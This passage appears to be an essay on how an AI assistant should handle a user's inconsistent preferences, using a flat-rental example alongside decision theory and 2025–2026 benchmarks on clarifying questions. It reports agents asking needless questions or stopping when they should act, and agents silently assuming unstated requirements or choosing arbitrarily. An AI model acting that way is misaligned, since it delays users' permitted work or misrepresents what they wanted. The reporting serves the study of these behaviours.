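Their main objection is that a person's choices could still depend on how the options are presented even if he made no errors. They imagine Joe, who chooses between cake and fruit in a cafeteria and takes whichever is at the front of the counter. They then give him unlimited intelligence, memory, information and self-control, and call the result SuperReasoner. He knows exactly what the fruit would do for his health and how much he would enjoy the cake. If these facts don't determine which is better overall, and he still feels drawn to whichever is at the front, he breaks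 no rule of reasoning by following that inclination. His choices can then depend on the display just as Joe's do.

If we insist that a rational person must rank every pair of options, SuperReasoner would have to invent a ranking of cake and fruit, perhaps arbitrarily, and we would have no reason to say that Joe had held it all along. Infante and colleagues conclude that purification assumes an "inner rational agent", a part of each person that already has consistent preferences but is kept from acting on them by ordinary psychology. They know of no psychological evidence for such an agent.

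Hausman replied that we can sometimes identify what matters most to a person without imagining an inner agent. If Joe generally cares about his health and deeply regrets his sugar binges, that is evidence that he prefers the fruit. Hausman also suggested testing people's preferences in experiments that present the options without bias. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *‘On the Econ within’*, answer this second suggestion with preference reversals, in which people rank two bets differently when choosing between them than when pricing them, though neither procedure looks biased. Joe's regret can also depend on the setting. He may regret the cake when he looks in the mirror, but he might have felt regret in the cafeteria if he had brought too little money to buy it. Asking which setting shows his true self does not help, because the answer could depend on the setting too.

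This shows that nobody can assume a true preference in every case, but there can still be evidence of one in particular cases. A user who has complained about long commutes in every job, on good days and bad, has given better evidence of a true preference than a user who complained once on a wet Monday. Simonson, in *Will I Like A "Medium" Pillow?*, accepts that context influences choices but argues that people also have inherent preferences, which do not depend on context and matter most when people experience the thing itself. Research Live's *Why do I like pillows?* gives the example of liking to face forwards on a moving train, and adds that people may be unaware of some of these preferences.

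*Preference construction and preference stability* (2008), a reply to Simonson, objects that the notion of an inherent preference is unclear and that constructed preferences can also be stable. It adds that construction can influence how people experience a thing, as well as what they predict they will like. Someone who chose the far flat for its low rent may mind the train less because they decided it was worth it. Even if a lasting dislike of trains is inherent, it doesn't determine how many euros a person would give up to save a minute of travel.

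Bleichrodt and his colleagues admitted that the existence of true preferences is controversial, and defended their method as the best available when someone has to decide using poor data. Infante and colleagues accept this more modest version of purification, which they call regularisation. They compare it to mapping unemployment when some people have two homes and others have none. The researcher has to assign each person a location, but does not claim to have discovered where they really live. An assistant could likewise combine a user's conflicting answers into one weight, as long as it did not present the result as what the user had wanted all along.

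### Keeping only what holds across questions

Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, propose a standard that makes no claim about what lies behind people's choices. Let X be a set of options and d an "ancillary condition", meaning a feature of the situation that may affect the choice but that the adviser does not count as part of the options, such as the order of a list. C(X, d) is the set of options that the person is willing to choose from X under condition d. G is the collection of situations (X, d) that the adviser accepts as evidence. Then

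x P* y if and only if y ∉ C(X, d) for every (X, d) in G where X contains both x and y.

In other words, x ranks above y if the person never chooses y when x is available.

Suppose that the assistant will rent whichever flat the user's reply favours, so that answering a question amounts to choosing. Let d₁ be the question about importance and d₂ the question about money. Then

C({A, B}, d₁) = {A} and C({A, B}, d₂) = {B}.

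The first choice rules out B P* A and the second rules out A P* B, so the relation doesn't rank the two flats. Bernheim and Rangel write this as A I* B, which means only that the person sometimes chooses each when the other is available.

Other flats can still be ranked against A and B. If the user never picks the €2,100 flat an hour from work when A or B is available, A and B both rank above it. A and B could also be ranked against each other if the difference in their rents were small or large enough. The four weighting methods in the earlier example implied that saving 30 minutes was worth between €300 and €1,350 a month. If flat A cost only €250 more than flat B, all four would favour A, and if it cost €1,400 more, all four would favour B. The actual difference is €400, so the methods disagree.

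P* never contains a cycle. Suppose x P* y, y P* z and z P* x. With all three options available, the person could not choose y because of x, z because of y, or x because of z. But they have to choose something, so the three rankings cannot all be true. Bernheim and Rangel also prove that P* never contradicts a choice that the adviser accepts as evidence, and that any other relation with this property ranks fewer pairs. A stronger verdict on A and B would therefore have to contradict one of the user's answers or exclude it from the evidence.

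Infante and colleagues call the basic criterion "rather unhelpful" because it gives no ranking when choices conflict, which is when an adviser most needs one. The remedy is to exclude some situations from G, which can add rankings but never remove any. Bernheim and Rangel think this is justified when the person misperceived the options. They give the example of American visitors to Britain who step into the road after looking only to the left, a choice that doesn't show they wanted to be hit by a car.

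This test can change the result for the flats. Direct rating and the Analytic Hierarchy Process both favoured A, but the user had to imagine the rents and journey times. If the user imagined the wrong ones, those answers were not about A and B and can be excluded. Only swing weighting and matching then remain, and both favour B, so B ranks above A (B P* A). If the user knew all four numbers and still said that the commute mattered more, the answers can't be excluded on this ground, and neither flat ranks above the other.

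Bernheim and Rangel also count failures of attention as a reason to exclude an answer, but this reason is harder to apply reliably. Naming a sum seems to draw people's attention to money, and choosing seems to draw it elsewhere. Someone could use the first effect to exclude the user's stated sum and the second to exclude the user's choice, which would leave no evidence.

They are doubtful about several other ways of breaking the tie. Asking the person which answer should count only produces another choice, and the adviser would need a reason to trust it over the first two. Going with the majority of answers does not work because one can invent any number of variants of the same question, and people may think best in a situation that rarely occurs. Favouring coherent answers has the problem that every answer is coherent on its own.

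### Building the answer well

A different approach is to judge an answer by how the person arrived at it. Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1992) developed this idea in *Valuing Environmental Resources* for contingent valuation, a survey method that asks people what they would pay for things without a market price, such as cleaner air. They argue that the designers of such a survey should build "a defensible expression of value" rather than try to uncover a value people already hold.

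In one experiment on how serious people consider different causes of death, respondents compared a death from each cause with a standard loss to society and answered with a multiple, such as twice or half as serious. The standard loss was $1 million for one group and $10,000 for another. For a death caused by alcohol, the average multiple was 0.91 in the first group and 0.89 in the second. Across all 34 causes, the two groups' averages had a correlation of 0.94, but the implied dollar values differed by a factor of about 100. People seemed to have firm views about which deaths were worse, but not about how much money each death was equivalent to.

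If people form a sum only when asked for one, there is no existing value to check it against, so Gregory and colleagues propose criteria for the process. The method should accommodate all the dimensions of value that matter to people, which means finding out what those are before describing the options. It should avoid leading people to refuse to answer. In one study, 35% of respondents either would not name a sum for cleaner air or said zero, although they valued it highly on other scales. The method should also exclude considerations irrelevant to the decision, such as who caused the damage when the law requires a value for the damage itself.

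The first of these applies easily to choosing a flat. An assistant that asks only about rent and commuting may never learn that the user wants to live near a sister. The third needs more care, because the decision is private. If the user dislikes a landlord, the assistant has no authority to call that irrelevant.

Payne and colleagues proposed their "building code" for the same purpose. It describes faults that can occur while people construct preferences and gives guidelines for reducing them. They add that the code should depend on whether the aim is design or prediction. Gregory and colleagues note, for example, that a survey meant to predict a public vote should include anything that will sway the voters, even if it would be irrelevant to assessing damages. By the same logic, an assistant predicting which flat the user would click on should account for the order of the listings, while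 one helping the user decide should try to remove the influence of that order.

*Toward an Improved Methodology to Construct and Reconcile Decision Analytic Preference Judgments* describes an attempt to apply the code with two managers of oyster habitats. The managers first learned the judgement tasks on problems unrelated to their work, using values the analysts supplied. They then practised on a familiar decision before turning to the habitats. The resulting weights appeared free of the prominence effect.

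The result is at most encouraging, since it comes from only two people. The whole approach also has a problem, because the prominence effect is a difference between two procedures, and removing it makes them agree without showing that they agree on the right weight. A badly designed training session could produce the same agreement by teaching people to give the analyst's preferred answer.

Two good procedures can also disagree. In the earlier example, the user would pay €300 to save 30 minutes, which favours flat B, but would accept only 25 extra minutes to save €400, which favours flat A. Both questions are careful and state the relevant numbers. A defender of the procedural view can reply that a good process would show the user both answers and let them revise. If the user then settles on one, they will have considered the conflict before choosing, which they had not done when they gave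 the first two answers. If they don't settle on one, the process has produced no answer, and the architect has to say so.

*The Rationality of Preference Construction (and the Irrationality of Rational Choice)* (Hill, 2008) helps separate conflicts that a better process should eliminate from those that may remain. Hill accepts that it is irrational to judge a treatment differently when its success rate is reworded as a failure rate, and seeing both descriptions together should correct this. But she argues that it can be rational not to have a complete and stable ranking of everything one might want. On her view, a person can reasonably wait to work out the value of a commute until they need to.

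### Protecting the opportunity to choose

Robert Sugden, a critic of purification, thinks economists should stop looking for the preference that an adviser ought to satisfy. Under his 2004 opportunity criterion, it is good for people to have the opportunity to get whatever they may turn out to want, whether or not their wants are consistent. Infante and colleagues explain that this fits a view of citizens as principals and public officials as their agents. People who know that their choices depend on context may still want their agents to respect those choices.

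A person who would pay €300 on Monday and €500 on Thursday for a shorter commute has no single price for it. Sugden's criterion requires only that the person can make either deal when they want to.

Others can exploit people whose preferences are inconsistent, as the experimenter showed the students who priced a bet above one they preferred. A familiar objection is therefore that such people need protection, but Infante and colleagues note that consistent preferences are not the only defence. Someone who refuses every exchange, whatever they own, is safe from this kind of exploitation, although no single ranking of options explains their behaviour. Similarly, an assistant could refuse to pay fees for swapping back and forth between two flats without knowing which one the user prefers.

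More opportunities may not always help. Bernheim and Rangel describe a shopper who takes strawberry jam when there is only one other flavour, but leaves with nothing when there are thirty. Sugden's criterion counts the larger selection as better because the strawberry jam is still available. That is reasonable for a shop, but less satisfying for a user who went to an assistant because 200 listings were too many.

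Thaler and Sunstein point out that a cafeteria manager has to put some food at the front, and so will influence customers whatever happens. One can accept this and still object to a manager who arranges the counter in order to change what people buy. But the criterion does not determine which food the manager should put first, or which of two flats an assistant should show first on a screen.

### When neither option is better

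The user's answers may conflict because neither flat is better. The obvious interpretation is that A and B are equally good, in which case the assistant could toss a coin.

Philosophers use the small-improvement argument to show that this reading can be wrong. Suppose the landlord cuts the rent of flat A from €1,400 to €1,390, and call the result A⁺. The user prefers A⁺ to A, so if A and B were equally good, A⁺ would be better than B. But a €10 cut is unlikely to make A better than B, because the rent difference is now €390, still between the €300 and €675 that two of the user's answers imply. If A⁺ is not better than B, then A and B were not equally good, even though we supposed that neither was better.

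That supposition is the weak point. One flat may be better for the user, who doesn't know which, and a €10 discount may be too small to remove the doubt. In *The Possibility of Parity* (2002), the philosopher Ruth Chang replies with cases where there seems to be nothing left to discover, such as which of two drinks in front of you tastes better. A user who has never taken the train from flat B still has something to discover, so the argument is more convincing for someone who has lived with both commutes and is still torn.

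If neither flat is better and they are not equal, they may be incomparable, meaning that no comparison holds between them. Chang argues that many such options are comparable but "on a par", a fourth relation alongside better, worse and equal. Her argument can be adapted to the flats. A flat 50 minutes from work at €1,390 is clearly worse than flat A, which costs €10 more and is 20 minutes away. If the rent of the distant flat falls €10 at a time to €1,000, it becomes flat B. It is hard to believe that any one of these cuts makes the two flats incomparable. If none does, A and B are comparable. Critics reply that arguments built from many small steps are unreliable, because the same reasoning could show that no number of grains of sand makes a heap.

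Isaac Levi, in *Hard Choices* (1986), proposes a way to choose when a conflict of values remains unresolved. He counts an option as admissible if it is best under at least one weighting of values that the person has not ruled out. Suppose the user has not ruled out any weight for rent between 0.40 and 0.60, and a third flat, C, costs €1,200 and is 36 minutes from work. The additive model from the earlier example gives these values.

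| Weight of rent | Flat A | Flat B | Flat C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.67 | 0.48 | 0.56 |
| 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.54 |

Flat C, the compromise, is not best at any weight of rent. Flat A is best when the weight is below 0.529 and flat B is best when it is above, so A and B pass Levi's test and C fails. C would not be ruled out under the relation P*, because if only two flats were available, the user would choose C over B at a weight of 0.40 and C over A at 0.60. An assistant that recommends the middle option to someone who is torn may therefore be recommending a flat that isn't best under any weighting. This assumes linear values. If the first minutes off a long commute are worth more than later ones, C could be best.

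Levi lets a person choose among the admissible options using a further consideration, such as which has the least bad worst outcome, even though the conflict remains unresolved. In her later work, Chang argues that when options are on a par, a person can create a reason to favour one by committing to it. For example, if the user commits to living near work, the short commute comes to count for more with them.

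Critics worry that this would let people justify anything by wanting it firmly enough. Chang answers that commitment can create such reasons only when the other reasons don't settle the choice, so nobody can justify taking the flat at €2,100 just by committing to it. Commitment also has to be more than the temporary shift in ratings that Simon and his colleagues observed when students chose between jobs.

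### What an assistant could do

Under purification, an assistant could overrule one of the user's answers if it could identify the mistake behind it, such as a misread rent. It has found no such mistake in the answers about flats A and B. It could regularise the answers into a single weight of, say, 0.50 and rent flat A, but it should then tell the user that it produced that weight by averaging their answers.

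Under Bernheim and Rangel's standard, the assistant could drop the flat at €2,100 without asking. Renting either A or B would be consistent with the standard, because the user chose each in some situation, but the assistant could not claim that either was better for the user unless it had evidence that the user had misunderstood a question.

Under the procedural view, the assistant could act on an answer it had helped the user build if it could defend how it had helped. It would have to find out what else the user cares about, state the actual rents and journey times, and show the user any answers that conflict, so a single question about importance would not be enough.

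Sugden's criterion suggests keeping both flats available and letting the user take either. If the user says "you choose", that is also a choice to respect, although it doesn't specify which flat to rent.

On Levi's account, the assistant could rule out flat C and then, if the user had handed over the decision, choose between A and B on a further consideration such as the notice period. On Chang's account, the assistant can do less. It can explain that more calculation won't settle the matter, but it can't make the commitment for the user. If it signs the lease for flat A, the user will have a shorter commute without having decided that this is what they care about.

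## When should an assistant ask, and what should it ask?

An assistant that can't choose between flats A and B from what the user has already said can always ask another question. Decision theorists judge a question by its value of information, which is the expected value of the best action the assistant could choose after hearing the answer, minus the expected value of the best action it could choose now. The assistant should ask if this difference outweighs the time and effort of asking.

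### What a question is worth

Suppose the assistant thinks the weight of rent is either 0.40 or 0.60, with equal probability. The additive model from the earlier example gives these values.

| Weight of rent | Flat A | Flat B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.667 | 0.483 |
| 0.60 | 0.500 | 0.600 |
| Average | 0.583 | 0.542 |

If the assistant acts now, it should rent flat A, which has an expected value of 0.583. If the user's answer revealed the weight perfectly, the assistant would rent A at a weight of 0.40 and B at a weight of 0.60, for an expected value of

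0.5 × 0.667 + 0.5 × 0.600 = 0.633.

The question is therefore worth 0.05, before subtracting the cost of asking it.

Asking helps only if the weight is 0.60, because the assistant would otherwise have rented the wrong flat. At that weight, the user would pay €300 a month to save 30 minutes, but flat A costs €400 more than flat B, so renting A would leave the user €100 a month worse off. The chance of this is one half, so asking saves an average of €50 a month, which is well worth a minute of the user's time.

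The question is worth less if the user's answer is unreliable. It is worth 0.022 if the answer is right 80% of the time, and nothing if the answer is right 60% of the time, because flat A is then the better choice whatever the user says.

Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, write the value of asking question a, after a conversation h, as

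V(a | h) = E[max E(U(y) | h, a, o)] − max E(U(y) | h).

Here o is the user's answer, y is the outcome the assistant produces, and U is the user's utility. Each maximum is over the possible outcomes, and the outer expectation averages over the answers the user might give. The formula has no penalty for asking, because the researchers limit the number of questions instead. In their example, a user requests a picture of a family having breakfast. The assistant could ask what the family is eating or what wood the table is made of. If the picture is for a furniture catalogue, the question about the table is probably worth more.

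How disruptive a question is depends on what else the user is doing. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) considers people who supervise several agents, meaning AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves with tools such as a web browser. It describes two coding agents that are both waiting for an answer from the same person. Each question then interrupts the person and delays the other agent's work. Sometimes an agent can find the answer without asking, for example in a project's tests. An assistant should likewise look up the user's office address before asking how far away a flat is, but it can't look up how much the user minds the journey.

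### When the question determines the answer

The calculation assumes that the user's answer depends on the weight. Suppose instead that this user's answer always implies a weight of 0.40 when they choose directly between the flats, and 0.60 when they do a matching task. The assistant then knows each answer before it asks. A direct choice will point to 0.40 whichever weight is correct, so by Bayes' rule the probability that the weight is 0.40 stays at

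(1 × 0.5) / (1 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.5) = 0.5.

The value of the question falls from 0.05 to zero. An assistant that takes the answers at face value would still calculate a value of 0.05 for either question, then rent flat A after asking one and flat B after asking the other.

The assistant could correct for each format's effect on people's answers if it knew the size of that effect and if people had a true weight before they answered. A matching answer that implied a weight of 0.45 would then be informative, because it would be lower than usual. On the constructive view, however, the user had no weight until they answered, so the original odds of one half did not refer to any real quantity.

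The formula goes wrong in a different way if the question creates the weight. A direct choice would lead to flat A with a value of 0.667, and matching would lead to flat B with a value of 0.600, so the formula would rank the direct choice higher. But the two values come from different value functions, so the higher one doesn't show that the user is better off with a weight of 0.40.

### When no question is needed

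The assistant doesn't need to know the weight if every possible weight leads to the same flat. In *Ask, Relax, or Act?*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) build a rule around this. Γ(p) is the set of options that are acceptable if the user's preferences are p, given any limits the user has set. The assistant should act if a single option is in Γ(p) for every p that is still possible.

| Situation | Flat example | What the assistant should do |
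|---|---|---|
| One option is acceptable under every possible preference | The weight of rent is somewhere between 0.55 and 0.75 | Act, by renting flat B |
| Every possible preference has an acceptable option, but they have none in common | The weight is 0.40 or 0.60 | Ask |
| No option meets the user's limits | The user wants to pay at most €1,000 and travel at most 20 minutes | Relax, by proposing a change to one of the limits |

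The rule for acting works even if people form their preferences as they choose. If all the user's conflicting answers favour flat B, the assistant can rent it without deciding which answer is correct. The rule for asking is less reliable because it assumes that an answer will rule out some of the possibilities. If the user's answers vary with the format of the question, a new answer may only add another possibility.

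Relaxing a limit can also reintroduce the tradeoff. Li and colleagues require the model to propose the smallest permitted change, which they can calculate because each task is fully specified. The flat-hunter could raise the rent limit by €400 or the travel limit by 30 minutes. The assistant would have to know how much the user values those minutes to say which change is smaller.

Li and colleagues tested language models on 4,320 tasks, some of which involved a group choosing an apartment. The tasks came in pairs. In one task the model should act, and in the other it should ask or propose a change. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra made the right decision in 92.6% of tasks, and 303 of its 321 failures were in tasks where it should have acted. The same was true of 468 of the 551 failures by Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5. Both models were much better at noticing that something was missing than at recognizing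 when it didn't matter.

The required form of the reply also affected models' decisions about whether to ask, much as it affects the tradeoffs people make. On half of the tasks, Li and colleagues spelled out exactly what a reply should contain and asked for supporting evidence. GPT-6 Astra's accuracy rose from 92.6% to 97.6%, and Claude's from 85.7% to 94.2%.

When no single option suits every possible preference, an assistant that acts without asking has to assume something about what the user wants. *Ask Before You Optimize* (Ge, Lin and colleagues, 2026) calls it a silent assumption when an assistant treats a missing requirement as settled without checking it. For example, an assistant planning delivery routes might have every courier return to the depot, although the user never said whether they should. An assistant that rents flat A without comment has silently assumed that the weight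 of rent is below 0.529. It could instead tell the user that it is treating half an hour as worth more than €400 a month, so that the user can easily object.

Ge and colleagues consider a request complete only if every plausible way of filling the gaps leads to the same mathematical problem, which is a stricter test than the one Li and colleagues propose. Weights of 0.55 and 0.75 give different problems but lead to the same flat, so an assistant using the stricter test would ask about the weight even though the answer could not change its choice.

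### Asking about priorities or showing options

If a question is worthwhile, the assistant can ask about priorities or show concrete options. Suppose the user asks for a flat that costs at most €1,200. This limit excludes flat A and leaves flats B and C. Flat C costs €1,200 and is 36 minutes from work. If the weight of rent is 0.40, the user would like flat A best but has ruled it out. The assistant could ask how important the commute is, but an answer of "very" wouldn't show whether the user would pay more than €1,200. It could also show flats A and C together and ask which the user would take.

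*How Should Planning Agents ReSHAPE Their Search Space?* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared these approaches in travel planning. In one example, a traveller asks for restaurants rated at least 3.8 but would gladly accept a lower rating if meals cost less than half as much. The traveller can't say in advance how much lower, because that depends on which restaurants are available.

In each task, an agent starts with a list of conditions taken from the user's request. It can ask the user questions or show them plans to judge, and each answer or judged plan counts towards a limit of ten. The agent then submits a revised list of conditions, which can include tradeoffs, such as accepting a restaurant with a rating as low as 3.3 when its meals cost less than $30 on average. A separate planner searches for a plan that meets those conditions.

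A computer program plays the user, with a hidden utility function that determines which plans are acceptable. A plan is acceptable if it meets one condition that the user won't compromise on and is at least about as good as the best plan the original request allows. Zhang and colleagues can therefore check every possible plan. They score a list of conditions on recall, the share of acceptable plans that it admits, and precision, the share of admitted plans that are acceptable. Both measures give more weight to plans that are clearly good or clearly bad. The F1 score is their harmonic mean, so it is high only when both are high.

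The original requests allowed less than 1% of the acceptable plans. Adding one correct tradeoff raised this to 54%, and raised the share of tasks in which the planner found an acceptable plan from 12% to 55%. None of the 14 agent systems that Zhang and colleagues tested on travel allowed more than 32%. The agents used about three quarters of their actions to ask about preferences or check plans on their own, and only a tenth to show plans to the user.

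More capable models might both show more plans and revise the conditions better. To separate these two factors, Zhang and colleagues tested one model, Gemini 3.6 Flash, on four procedures with the same budget.

| Procedure | F1 score | Acceptable plans admitted | Tasks ending in an acceptable plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask about preferences | 5.3 | 10% | 22% |
| Check plans without consulting the user | 3.5 | 23% | 19% |
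| Show plans that break the conditions, one at a time | 15.0 | 44% | 35% |
| Show pairs of plans to test a possible tradeoff | 12.3 | 29% | 26% |
| Reference with one correct tradeoff | 21.5 | 54% | 55% |

Showing single plans scored 9.7 points higher than asking about preferences, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 15 points. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the gain was 11.2 points. Most of the improvement came early, and reactions beyond about the fourth did not make the planner more likely to find an acceptable plan.

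Questions might have done better in this comparison if the simulated user had given numbers or thresholds in its replies. Without them, the agent couldn't usefully ask a matching question, such as how cheap a meal would have to be to make up for a lower rating. The result supports showing plans over asking vaguely about priorities, but it doesn't show how either compares with the careful questions that decision analysts use.

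The simulated user also had a fixed utility function from the start, an assumption that conflicts with the constructive view. Showing a plan could reveal part of that function but not change it. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that real people may form or change their preferences as they see options, and that the experiment can't determine which approach works best when they do.

The researchers checked the simulated user against 20 people, who chose between plans in 12 scenarios. Most participants agreed with the simulation in 11 scenarios, and they split evenly in the other. But they were choosing for a traveller whose preferences the researchers had described, so the result shows that people can apply someone else's stated priorities in roughly the way the simulation does, not that they have fixed priorities of their own.

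Reacting to a concrete plan is also a kind of choice, and people tend to give the more important attribute extra weight when choosing. If the user sees flats A and C and takes A, the assistant has learnt that the €1,200 limit was not firm, but not that the user's earlier matching answer was wrong. The evidence therefore better supports showing options to find flats that the request wrongly excluded than to measure the weight of rent.

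An assistant can also bring up attributes that nobody has mentioned. In *Morae*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2025) studied four blind and low-vision people who used a web agent for a week. When one participant asked for the cheapest sparkling water, the agent picked one of several equally cheap products without mentioning that the others had different flavours or better ratings. The agent chose arbitrarily among several matching options in 13% of the requests it could carry out.

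Peng and colleagues then built an agent that pauses at such points and presents the differences. In a study with ten blind and low-vision participants, people using it chose options that matched their preferences better than those they chose with agents that did not pause in this way, including OpenAI's Operator. An assistant comparing two flats at the same rent and distance could point out that one is on the fifth floor without a lift. In these cases the user can react to a new fact and may not need to weigh anything against it.

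### Training assistants to ask

Developers can train an assistant to ask better questions, but this takes far more conversations than people could supply. Another language model therefore usually simulates the user, and what the assistant learns depends on the information available to the simulated user.

Pranav M R and colleagues gave their simulated user a complete answer. They took detailed descriptions of photographs, removed between 1 and 15 details from each, and rewrote the rest as a short request. The assistant had to recover the missing details by asking. During training, the researchers rewarded it based on the share of them it recovered.

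When the assistant could ask one question per missing detail, it recovered 78% of the missing details after training, compared with 28% before. When it couldn't ask any questions, it recovered 14% after training and 15% before, so it had learnt to ask better questions rather than to guess better. It was less good at judging when to stop. When the trained assistants could choose how many questions to ask, they asked fewer on average and recovered 7 to 13 percentage points fewer of the details.

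The researchers then tested the trained and untrained assistants with 76 people over 456 rounds. Each participant looked at a picture, wrote a request for it, and answered as many questions as they liked, up to 15. With the trained assistant, they answered an average of 2.8 questions instead of 4.9 and finished in 440 seconds instead of 534. The pictures were also closer to the original. But the questions were longer, and the average conversation grew from 195 words to 267. An assistant that counts only its questions may therefore underestimate the user's work.

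Participants could look at the target picture throughout, so every question had an answer they could check. Pranav M R and colleagues acknowledge that people who delegate a task often have uncertain or changing preferences. Their results are good evidence about asking for facts the user knows, such as the date they start work or whether they own a car, but weaker evidence about asking what half an hour is worth to them.

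*DiscoverLLM* (Kim, Lee et al., 2026) trains assistants for users who don't yet know what they want. Its simulated user has a tree of goals, from general to specific, but can express only the ones it has discovered. It might begin by asking for a poem about an animal. If the assistant writes about a dog, the user may realise that it wants a poem about a pet. The user can't yet answer "What type of pet?", but it can discover that it wants a cat if the assistant asks about one or includes one in a draft. Training rewards the assistant for each goal the user discovers and penalises very long replies.

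This training usually helped in simulations, but not always. In creative writing, the best version of one model scored 45.2 for goals discovered, compared with 39.0 for the same model when it was only instructed to help users explore. In technical writing, training another model didn't improve on the untrained version. Telling that model to help users explore, without training it, made it worse on all three kinds of task, because it mostly asked questions that the simulated users couldn't answer. The simulation's design is partly responsible for that failure, so the result can't show how often real people would be unable to answer.

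Kim and colleagues also had 75 people write a story, poem or personal essay with one of three assistants.

| Assistant | Participants rating the interaction 8 or more out of 10 |
|---|---|
| Trained to help users discover goals | 84% |
| Untrained | 80% |
| Untrained, with an instruction to help users explore | 72% |

With about 25 people in each group, the difference between 84% and 80% is one person. Participants using the trained assistant were also more satisfied with their finished writing and took less time. Some said it anticipated what they were thinking, while others found its options overwhelming or rather standardised.

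Although these simulated users form their requests as options appear, Kim and colleagues say they are modelling how people discover preferences, not how they construct them. The tree of goals exists before the conversation starts, so the assistant can only bring out preferences the user was already disposed to have. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that real users may build their goals entirely during the conversation, which would give the assistant more influence over the result.

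In the 75 real conversations used to check some of the paper's assumptions, only four people went back on an earlier preference. This is weak evidence against the idea that people form preferences as they choose, because someone can form a preference that way and then stick to it. A better test would be to show similar people different drafts at the start and see whether they end up wanting different things.

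Discovering a goal is also easier than settling a tradeoff. A writer who realises they want a tabby cat and an indoor setting can put both in the poem. But someone looking for a flat may discover that they want a short commute, a low rent and a balcony, and still not know which to give up.

### Developers' rules

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. The original version, announced in *Introducing the Model Spec*, included asking clarifying questions when necessary. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) wrote that an assistant taking actions should "reason about which actions are sensitive to assumptions about the user's intent" and ask questions as appropriate. This is close to the value of information, since a question matters only if a different assumption would change the best action.

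*Our approach to the Model Spec* says OpenAI expects agents to fill in missing details themselves while carefully controlling side effects in the real world. For example, an assistant could choose how to sort the listings without asking, but signing a lease is a large side effect.

OpenAI revised the Model Spec again on 29 October 2026. The release note (reproduced in Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, 2026) lists five values, including human agency and faithfulness to human intent. It also describes clearer guidance on how the model should understand what people intend, and revised guidance on side effects.

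Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) says that the company trains its Claude models to ask clarifying questions when a task is ambiguous, and encourages other developers to do the same. The assistant understands that the flat-hunter wants low rent and a short commute, so the request is not ambiguous in the usual sense. The assistant doesn't know only how much extra rent they would pay for a shorter commute, which they may not have decided themselves. An assistant following the October 2025 wording would have good reason to ask, because its choice of flat depends on the tradeoff it assumes. It would still have to decide whether to offer a choice or ask a matching question.

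### How often agents ask

Some of the best evidence from real use comes from Anthropic's study of about 500,000 sessions with Claude Code, its programming agent, from late 2025 and early 2026. The agent asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. Cosmic, a software company, reports that on the most complex tasks the agent asked for clarification in 16.4% of turns, while people interrupted it in 7.1%.

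Claude Code most often stopped work to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops). It stopped to clarify a vague or incomplete request 13% of the time. The agent may therefore already show options more often than it asks what people meant, at least in programming. However, Claude itself classified the reasons, and Anthropic cautions that the agent may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions.

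How often assistants ask questions varies widely between models and tasks. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026), GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52% of its long tasks and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23%. GPT-5.2 tended to ask about specific alternatives, such as whether to use data from the financial or the calendar year, while Claude asked broader questions, such as what format the user wanted.

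*PersonaCUABench* (2026) tested newer models on websites, with language models playing users who left some requirements unsaid. When the task was to find information, GPT-6 Astra asked a question in 23.0% of runs, Claude Opus 5.5 in 11.8%, and no other model in more than 5%. When the task was to take an action, agents asked in 78% of runs if the user wanted to review the action first and in 16% if the user told them to go ahead.

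An agent can also succeed without asking when it should have asked. In *EgoUseBench* (2026), four models had to work out which item a user meant before selecting it on a website. They selected the right item in 78 of 112 runs, but in 69 of those 78, at least two items still fitted the request. The agent had received an answer that identified the item only three times. An assistant that always rented flat A would likewise be right for half of the users in the earlier calculation, and its record would not show whether it had understood them or guessed.

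Asking more often would not necessarily help, because many questions are not about the missing information. Of the 609 questions that agents asked in *PersonaCUABench*, only 24% were about a requirement the user had left out. Another 53% were about something the user had already stated, and the remaining 23% were unrelated to any requirement.

The answers could mislead the agents too. In 78% of their answers, the simulated users added details that weren't in the task, and in 9% they contradicted it. Runs with a contradictory answer scored 0.14 on average, and the others scored 0.29. In one task, the agent asked which year the user meant. All four simulated users named 2025 or 2026, although the website only had data for 2024, and all four runs failed. The agent succeeded on the original version of the task, in which it didn't ask. A flat-hunter with no preference about districts might likewise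 name a district because the assistant asked, and the assistant might then rule out a flat they would have been happy to take.

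## Does the assistant's way of asking shape the answer?

If the user works out while answering how much rent matters, whoever words the question and picks the examples influences the answer, whether or not they intend to.

Doctors faced this difficulty long before AI assistants existed. Slovic reports a 1991 argument about informed consent by the philosopher Douglas MacLean. Patients once left decisions to the doctor. Under the newer model of shared decision making, the doctor informs and advises, and the patient is mainly responsible for choosing. This respects the patient's autonomy and protects the doctor from the charge of imposing an unwanted treatment. But if the patient forms a preference from the way the doctor frames the options and asks for an answer, the doctor is helping to construct that preference. MacLean concluded that the new model makes the doctor's role harder and riskier.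 He thought doctors should take part in this construction consciously but without dominating the patient. He offered no simple rules for doing so, but said it needs more back-and-forth than the usual consent procedure.

An assistant that rents flat A and tells the user "you said the commute mattered more" relies on the defence MacLean rejected. How badly that defence fails depends on how much the assistant's way of asking can change the user's answer.

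### A box already ticked

Some of the best evidence comes from advance directives, documents in which people state what care they want if they become too ill to decide. In *Default Options In Advance Directives Influence How Patients Set Goals* (2013), Halpern, Loewenstein and colleagues gave real directives to outpatients with incurable lung diseases. All three versions of the form offered the same options. One already had an X beside comfort care, meaning relief of pain and suffering, another had an X beside extending life, and the third had no marks. Patients could cross out a marked option and initial a different one. *Effect of default options in advance directives on hospital-free days* (2020) describes a larger trial of the same kind, which randomised 515 patients. The table shows what share of the patients who returned a completed form chose comfort care.

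| Option already marked | 2013 trial | 2020 trial |
|---|---|---|
| Comfort care | 77% | 63.5% |
| None | 61% | 49.5% |
| Extending life | 43% | 37.5% |

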